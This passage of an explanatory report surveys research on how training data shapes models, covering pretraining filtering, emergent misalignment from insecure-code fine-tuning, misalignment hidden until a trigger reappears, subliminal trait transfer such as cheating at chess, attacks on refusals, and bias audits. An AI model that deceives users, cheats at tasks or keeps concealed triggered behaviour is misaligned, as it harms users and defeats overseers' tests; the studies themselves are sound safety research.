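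The researchers suspect that removal works for biology but not for toxic language because precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Removing a whole subject also leaves a model less related text to guess from than deleting individual sentences, as Sindlinger and colleagues did.

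### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence on it is a problem. If an article about growing vegetables indoors mentions *E. coli* once, a strict filter discards the gardening advice along with the medical sentence, while a lenient one keeps both. A model can learn from many such fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

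Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They labelled a sample of tokens with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which respond to medical language. They then trained a small classifier to label the whole dataset with little compute. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to an illness or to a computer program.

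Two methods removed the medical tokens. In loss masking, the model reads a medical token but isn't penalised for failing to predict it, so it isn't trained to produce that token. The other method replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. For the same loss of medical ability, both methods reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect in computing power. With token removal, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Token removal specifically prevents models from training to predict medical tokens, so this measure somewhat overstates how well it works. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their answers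 to everyday health questions were often nonsense, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. This is encouraging because the models that worry developers are far bigger than the ones tested. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites another study that found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

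A model trained without data on a dangerous subject might fail to recognise requests about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token removal helps because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why their filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer could therefore use the method to make a model refuse a whole subject, but probably not to make it refuse only some questions within that subject.

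### When to add safety data, and what to add

Filtering needs to start early. *DETER* (2026) notes that Rathi and Radford got weaker results when they began loss masking later in training. By then the model has already learned from the text the filter is meant to catch. By contrast, Tice and colleagues could add examples of good behaviour at the very end.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data was introduced. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, starting with text that contained no harmful pages. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added three kinds of safety data: harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and harmful text with warning markers. A fourth model was trained only on the safe text.

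With ordinary text generation, the models that got the safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest before any post-training, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After harmless training on mathematics problems, which can weaken safety behaviour, starting the safety data at 20% worked best. But starting it at 0% worked best with a method that generates several continuations at once and drops those that the model is likely to follow with a warning marker, probably because longer training with the markers made the model better at predicting where they belong.

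Models that started training on safety data earlier also saw more of it in total, so the experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone doesn't explain the results, because the model with the most safety data wasn't always the safest. The poor result for the safe-only model fits the suspicion in *Deep Ignorance* that removing text is a weak way to change a tendency.

A model can also work out harmful information from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, demonstrated this with an invented world of drugs and their effects. "Drug B leads to heart failure" is a useful warning about a side effect. "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" contains the same fact, but it answers someone who wants to know how to cause heart failure. The researchers treated only statements in this reverse direction as unsafe. They trained small models on several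 versions of the text, taught them all to refuse harmful questions, and then tried to break the refusals. In one test they wrote the first words of the model's answer for it, and in another they trained it further on harmless data. The models gave harmful answers this often:

| Treatment of the pretraining text | After a supplied opening | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unsafe statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
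| Rewrite unsafe statements with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of a harmful effect | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Remove unsafe statements and add safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every mention of a harmful effect from the training data worked, but it cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. Reflections are short verdicts, safe or unsafe, placed after each passage of training text. The model learns to write these verdicts along with the rest of the text, so it also writes them after its own answers. The training text ends after an unsafe verdict, which teaches the model to stop there too.

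The researchers then tried reflections on real web text, with a small classifier supplying a verdict after every hundred words or so. Models with up to 4 billion weights trained on this text resisted attacks better than models without reflections. They also caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for models that learned to write reflections only in post-training.

However, these results depend on a company controlling how customers retrain and run its model. After further training on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 7% of the time with these controls in place, and 79.5% of the time when Li and colleagues removed them. Reflections are a poor substitute for filtering in open-weight models, because a user can train a model to stop judging its answers much more easily than they can teach it a missing subject.

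### Bad code and bad behaviour

In the experiments above, researchers chose data on a subject to change behaviour on that subject. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that narrow data can have much broader effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, at the time one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The fine-tuned model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

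The control experiments suggest why. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises them and reports that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The assistant writes the same flawed code in the educational and original versions, but in the original it harms a user who trusted it, and the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would do this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a later study found some misalignment after training on the educational version, so the request probably reduces the effect without always removing it.

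The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data.

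How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the original result with GPT-4o, whose rate of deceptive answers rose by 23 percentage points. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a replication on 12 open-weight models found the effect consistently in only two, and that it was concentrated in the largest models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models tested, including two large open-weight models from the Qwen family. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a dataset that was harmless for a small model will be harmless for a large one.

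Training on good examples can hide misalignment caused by earlier data without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models that were trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. These models gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. When the researchers added an instruction that resembled the original coding data, one model again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight test questions. A developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the later training had worked.

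Better pretraining data didn't prevent emergent misalignment either. All four of Tice and colleagues' models showed it after narrow fine-tuning, including the one whose pretraining data included millions of stories about well-behaved AI.

### Traits hidden in ordinary data

A careful expert could find the security flaws in Betley and colleagues' dataset. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that contain no visible sign of it.

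*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

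This seems to happen because the teacher and the student begin with the same weights. One hypothesis is that models can't adjust the probability of each word independently, so an instruction that makes "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. Training the student to produce those numbers then makes "cat" more likely too. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has different weights and presumably different associations between words and numbers.

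Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The factor α sets the size of the change, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 values instead of about 16.8 million. The student may then have too little freedom to learn the number patterns separately from the teacher's preference, and so reproduce them by moving towards that preference. In these experiments, the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

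The effect also depended heavily on whether the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) matched the one used in training. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt matched. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the original model's 9%.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is not purely a product of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues say that OpenAI doesn't disclose how this service works, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes it as training all of a model's weights. If that is correct, the effect can occur without LoRA.

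Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that more than simple preferences can pass between models. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. They then removed anything about counting letters or spelling and trained a student on the remaining answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44%, while a student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions stayed at 27%. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at computer chess generated lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

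These results show that the effect can matter for safety, but they don't establish how common it is. All the students in the main experiments used LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' objection still applies. In the chess experiment, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry far more information than the numbers themselves. A published text dataset contains only the chosen tokens, so the letter-counting experiment, which used ordinary text, is the better guide to what such a dataset could pass on.

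### What reading the data can miss

Dataset makers often check their work by reading a sample. This can find mislabelled comments, broken text and documents on unwanted subjects. A reader who knew enough about security would also have found the flawed code, but would still have had to guess that training on it would affect conversations about other things, and that the same code would do much less harm after a different request. A reviewer who checked only the assistant's answers would have seen no difference between the two datasets.

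Reading the data more carefully doesn't prevent subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrase ordinary sentences, and kept only the faithful paraphrases. Student models trained on them still picked up the preference. For dolphins, it rose by 19 percentage points when the sentences were about something else and by 18 points when their content contradicted the preference. If the forum's owners used a language model to write extra comments for their training dataset, they could read every comment, find nothing wrong and still pass on a trait from that model to a detector built on the same model.

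Automatic checks for subliminal learning have had mixed success. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that attribution methods don't reliably filter it out. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming performance on the task or needing to know the trait in advance. The same study found subliminal transfer in all eight fine-tuning tasks it tried, but the strength of the transfer varied widely between traits. In a summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients from data that transmits a trait this way point partly in the direction of the teacher's trait, which might help auditors detect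 it.

A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote each synthetic example and test that model for unwanted behaviour, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests. Dataset makers can do this only if they know where their text came from, and web pages rarely include the name of the language model that wrote them.

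## Experiments that compare data with other causes

The labelling and pretraining experiments mostly varied only the data, so they don't show whether data decisions matter more than a model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), its training settings, the people who write the code, or luck. Few researchers have varied both the data and one of these other causes in the same study.

### Three datasets and two architectures

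In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of pretraining data and five other design choices. They trained small language models on C4, on a version of the Pile without copyrighted text, and on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They also varied the architecture, model size, optimiser settings, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and context length (how much text the model reads at once). Counting models that other groups had published, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

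For each checkpoint they measured the loss, or average prediction penalty, on ordinary text and on benchmark questions. For the questions, they counted only the model's loss on the correct answer. Each checkpoint then becomes a point on a graph, with its loss on ordinary text on the horizontal axis and its benchmark loss on the vertical axis. As a model trains, its points move down and to the left and trace out a loss-to-loss curve. The curves closely follow the formula

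L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x is the loss on ordinary text and L_y is the loss on the benchmark. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that unlimited training on that dataset could reach, and the researchers fitted K and κ to the points.

A change that makes a model better or worse overall moves its points along the same curve, but the points move to a new curve if the model becomes better at the benchmark than its loss on ordinary text would suggest. Only changing the training data moved the curve much. The area between the curve for different data and each of the other curves was 0.17 to 0.22, compared with at most 0.03 between any two of the other curves.

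Four of the models show the pattern. Each has about 420 million weights and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the most common design for language models, and Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Besides HellaSwag and MMLU, the table includes PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

| Model | Training data | Loss on educational web text | HellaSwag loss | PIQA loss | MMLU loss |
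|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 |

All four models predicted educational web text about equally well. On HellaSwag and PIQA, switching the architecture changed the loss by at most 0.04, while switching the dataset changed it by 0.29 to 0.42. On MMLU, the two models trained on C4 differed by 0.29, but switching the dataset still changed the loss more. Neither dataset was better on every test.

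A likely explanation is that all models trained on C4 reduce their loss on the same mix of text. When two of them predict web pages equally well, they have probably learned much the same things, even if one learned them faster. A model trained on the Pile learns from a different mix, so it has different strengths at the same loss on web pages. The formula is consistent with this explanation, since E_x and E_y, which set the point the curve approaches, depend on the dataset. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that the architectures learn similar internal representations, but leave the question open.

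They conclude that developers should choose data for the abilities they want and can choose the architecture for efficiency. This is reasonable advice, but comparing models at equal loss leaves out the main benefit of a better architecture or a bigger model, which is a lower loss. In the same experiments, shrinking Llama from 417 million to 365 million weights raised its average benchmark loss by 0.14 to 0.34, depending on the dataset. Switching the larger Llama from C4 to the Pile lowered that loss by only 0.10. The curves don't show the effect of size because the smaller model also got worse at ordinary text, so it stayed on the same curve. Likewise, the curves for Mamba and Llama could coincide even if Mamba needed twice as much compute to reach a given loss.

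The changes to the data were also drastic. The change closest to an ordinary data decision, removing duplicates from the Pile, moved the curve only slightly. Other design choices may matter too. Some published models fell off the expected curve, perhaps because they used the same table of numbers to represent input tokens and to predict the next one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite a study in which adding layers gradually during training changed how well a model's loss translated into benchmark accuracy.

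The researchers' own models had at most 420 million weights, and the largest published model they tested had 20 billion. All the results are losses of pretrained models, so they don't show how an assistant behaves after post-training. However, Tice and colleagues found that some effects of pretraining text persist through post-training.

### Biased programmers or biased data

When a hiring model underrates women, people tend to blame either the historical data or the programmers, most of whom are men. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested both explanations on about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical information found in a job application. Together, the programs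 made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The scores came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could check every prediction against a real result.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group got representative training data and the other three got a skewed sample. Of those three, one got no further help, one got a reminder that the data might be biased, and one got the reminder plus a plain-language paper on how to correct for skewed samples. In the trial's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the skewed sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit the stereotypes about who is good at maths. Its test scores were accurate, so the experiment tested the effect of skewed selection, not wrong labels. Selection also made Koh and Liang's data on diabetic children misleading.

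To measure bias, the researchers compared the predictions with the true scores. They also had each program score pairs of applicants who were identical except for their gender.

They found that most of the bias came from the training data. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But two men's prediction errors tended to be alike, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions cancelled more error than averaging two men's.

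Engineers with representative data also worked longer and responded more to the rewards on offer, which the researchers had randomised too. Presumably people try harder when they can see that another hour of work improves the result. This extra effort produced a third of the benefit of better data, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the data from that of the engineers.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing random error rather than bias. The paper on skewed samples reduced bias among engineers who understood it. But most engineers who received the paper didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Some engineers removed part of the bias without changing the data, so the skewed sample did not alone determine the outcome.

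The workshop paper gives these results mostly in words, without effect sizes. The finding that bias came "mostly" from the data would also depend on the design, because the researchers chose how skewed the sample was, and a milder skew would have left less bias for the data to explain. They could randomly assign datasets to programmers, but not genders or attitudes. All the engineers also received a finished dataset. In a company, the people who build the model might also decide whom the dataset includes, so a biased programmer could produce biased data.

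*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* describes 146 research teams that each estimated the effect of one policy three times. With few constraints, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the teams had to use a shared research design, the span rose to 4.0 points, largely because many didn't follow the design properly. When they also received already cleaned data, the span fell to 2.4 points. Data cleaning therefore seems to cause a good deal of the disagreement between analysts. However, all the teams did the three rounds in the same order, so practice may have reduced the disagreement. Estimating a policy's effect is also a different task from training a predictive model.

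### Whether bias is only a data problem

In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system, trained on photographs from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Stinson (2022) quotes the exchange in *Fuck the Algorithm* and argues that bias can also enter when people choose a problem, design an algorithm, build a model or put it to use. In one of Stinson's examples, the data was an accurate list of names. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order but couldn't hire teachers quickly enough, so children whose surnames began with Z, nearly all of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late.

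That was a simple sorting rule. For trained models, the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argues in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021) that a model can amplify the biases in its training data, and that some designs do this more than others. Changing the model's design can be less work than fixing the data, which is expensive and requires developers to know in advance which characteristics will cause trouble and to have labels for them. To rebalance their comments by dialect, the forum's owners would first have to suspect that dialect matters, and then find out the dialect of every comment. *Bias in the Machine?* adds that a model may still pick up the characteristic from other inputs that are correlated with it.

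Hooker names training length and differential privacy as design choices that can affect groups with few examples. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence a model. In the crude appeals model, such a limit would affect the small group most, because its appeals had the most influence.

The best-known evidence comes from compression, which shrinks models so that they can run on devices such as phones. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They shrank some by pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, and trained 30 models at each level of pruning. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the classifiers wrongly labelled someone blond rose by 50% for men and 6% for women.

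The contrast was smaller than those percentages suggest. The rate for men rose from 0.9% to about 1.4%, and for women from 4.1% to about 4.4%. The overall error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. Age made a clearer difference, since the error rate rose by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men. All the models learned from the same photographs, so pruning must have caused these changes. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) cites later studies in which pruned models also did badly on unusual examples.

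A defender of LeCun's view can reply that pruning only acted on a pattern already in the data. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%, and Hooker and colleagues themselves link the uneven damage to this imbalance. Before pruning, the classifiers already missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women. Pruning raised these figures to about 68% and 27%. The gap between men and women probably came mostly from the data, and it was far larger than the effect of pruning. Pruning might have affected both groups equally if the dataset had contained as many blond men as blond women, but Hooker and colleagues didn't test this.

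The reply is probably right about where the pattern came from, but it doesn't show that the model's design is harmless. In the appeals example, either a balanced sample or a more flexible model would have changed the prediction. When either change is enough, it makes more sense to ask which is easier to make than to ask what share of the error the data caused. For a developer who has already pruned a model too far, the easier change may well be keeping more of the weights.

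### Same data, same code, different models

If the dataset determined behaviour, training twice on the same data with the same code should produce two models that behave alike. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this on vision, language and medical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test examples. These models may behave very differently on other inputs. The procedure selects among them more or less arbitrarily, because it uses only the score they share.

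Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let β be the number of people that one infected person infects per day at the start, and let D be the average number of days that people stay infectious. Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Suppose the observed rate is 0.3. A disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 fits the data, and so does one with β = 0.4 and D = 10. In the standard model of epidemics, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak of the one-day disease, and about 40% at the peak of the ten-day disease. A program that fits β and D to the early case counts could return any pair with that growth rate, depending on where its search starts. More early case counts wouldn't show which pair is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

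Large neural networks have far more room for this kind of ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test set doesn't measure. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On a set of photographs showing objects in unusual positions and settings, overall accuracy varied much less, but any two copies disagreed on about half of the pictures.

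The seed also affected how much language models relied on stereotypes. The researchers pretrained BERT five times on the same text, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They tested for stereotypes by checking whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They correlated the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

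In a second task, working out who a pronoun refers to, the same kind of correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type. The five pretrained versions of BERT also differed by 3.35 points on a benchmark of social stereotypes, more than the gap between the top six models on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

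For medical systems, this could affect patients. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in some of their starting weights. They performed similarly on images from the types of camera in the training data but varied more on a type that was missing from it. With another model, which predicts kidney injury from hospital records, researchers shifted the recorded times of patients' tests, and one copy's risk estimates changed much more than another's. The two copies evidently relied to different degrees on when hospitals order tests, which can vary between hospitals.

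D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the data make nearly unavoidable. In one collection of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks carried information about the diagnosis that wasn't visible in the skin, so the most accurate model on that collection had to use them. Every well-trained copy should then fail in the same way on unmarked skin. Training several copies can therefore help identify the cause of a failure. If they all fail alike, the data are the most likely cause, and if only some fail, the data allowed a better model that the training procedure didn't reliably find.

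### What the random seed does to each version of the claim

These results contradict the strongest version of the claim, that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, because copies trained on the same dataset behaved differently. The seed can also set the order of the training examples, which is arguably part of the data, but the copies of the eye-disease model differed only in their starting weights.

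A better defence of Betker's claim is that it covers only models with enough weights and enough training, and the differences between seeds may disappear as models grow. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier, pretrained on 300 million pictures and fine-tuned with 30 different seeds. Its standard deviation across seeds was 0.8 points on pixelated photographs, compared with 2.4 for ResNet-50, but 1.9 points on low-contrast photographs, compared with 0.8. Magnusson and colleagues' language models also still varied between seeds at a billion weights. None of these models is close to the size of today's largest models, and training one that large fifty times to measure the spread would be extremely expensive. Betker's claim could still be true of some much larger model, but the available evidence gives no particular reason to expect it.

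The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that the dataset seems to determine much of a model's average performance on examples like those it was trained on. In this respect, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that very different architectures behaved alike, and datamodels predicted the average of many networks almost perfectly. Betker may well have noticed the same regularity. But training constrains a model's reliance on stereotypes, or its reaction to a new camera, only as far as these affect the training penalty. BERT's scores fit this account, since the five versions differed more in how often they preferred stereotyped sentences than in how well they picked sensible ones.

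The experiments clearly support the modest claim that changing the data can shift the whole range of models a procedure is likely to produce, even if the seed determines where in that range a particular model falls. They support Ng's claim that data decisions often matter more than other design choices only in particular comparisons. Data mattered more than architecture when Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models at equal loss, and more than the programmers' backgrounds in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues. Neither study compared the effects of data and design per dollar or per hour of work, a comparison that a team with a limited budget would want.

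Single training runs are as unreliable for judging stereotypes as for comparing data recipes. If a team rewrites some training sentences to weaken a gender stereotype and the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the new sentences may have had no effect, since changing only the random seed produced correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

Better data can also reduce underspecification. If the forum's owners add many friendly messages that contain swearing and many polite but cruel ones to both the training and test sets, their swearing detector will no longer score as well as a model that has learned something about abuse. The other remedy is to constrain the model directly. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a version of the kidney model without the time of day, it was just as accurate on the ordinary test.

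## Audits of systems in use

Auditors, unlike experimenters, start with a failure in a system someone else built and try to find its cause, often without seeing the training data. Several audits have traced failures to decisions about data, but some have much better evidence for the cause than others.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks patients by how much care they are likely to need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the largest of these tools.

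The tool took a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted the patient's total medical costs for the next. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th. The maker's crucial data decision was to use cost as a proxy label for the need for care.

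The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including the tool's inputs, its scores and each patient's later health and costs. They compared patients with equal scores. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

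Their costs, however, were about the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995, so the tool predicted cost well, as its maker intended. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which made cost a misleading measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap. Poorer patients may struggle to travel to appointments or fit them around work, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

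A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. A test set with cost labels would not have revealed this, and more claims records would only have improved the model's estimate of cost.

The researchers then tested the label directly. They trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, changing only what the models predicted. On the remaining third, they looked at the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

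| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less in how much cost or illness they captured, so a developer who compared only their accuracy could easily have missed the effect. This part of the audit is strong evidence that the label matters because it is a controlled training experiment.

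The study's best-known figures come from a different calculation. Its abstract states that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers started with the original scores and replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. These replacements used the patients' actual health, which a model can only predict. The 46.5% is therefore a measure of the disparity, and the table is a better guide to what a new label would achieve.

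Doctors made the final decision on most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 29.2% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen.

The researchers then contacted the tool's maker, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers suggested replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process. In a test on existing records, this change cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers described putting such improvements into the product as a future goal.

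Cost was an understandable choice of label, since the programme was partly meant to save money and cost was the industry standard. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while spending on ordinary care goes up. Avoidable cost would therefore have suited even the financial goal better. They also argue that developers can fix this kind of bias by changing the labels, without a new fitting method. New labels did remove much of the bias in their tests, but they didn't try a different fitting method with the old labels, so we can't tell from the study whether the data mattered more than the algorithm.

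Developers may be able to catch a bad label before they train a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the same three labels and identified the least biased one from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. Such a check needs little data, but it can only compare labels that somebody has thought of and recorded.

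### Face classifiers and skin type

Auditors of commercial software usually have less information, but they can send the software inputs and record its answers. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used this method to test three products that label a photographed face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

Existing collections of test photographs were unsuitable because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. A classifier could do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a high score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers treated the three lightest as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". In spring 2017, the products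 made errors at these rates:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for more than 60% of the errors for every product. Overall accuracy, which was between 87.9% and 93.7%, would have hidden most of this disparity.

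Poor photographs can't account for most of the gap in error rates. The European portraits tended to be sharper and varied less in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had good resolution, consistent lighting and a wide range of skin types. The error rates for darker women were still 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. None of the products made a mistake on a lighter-skinned South African woman, although there were only about 27 of them.

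None of the companies' documentation described the training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that the errors arose because the data contained too few people like those the products misclassified. They added that skin colour itself might not be the problem, because it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

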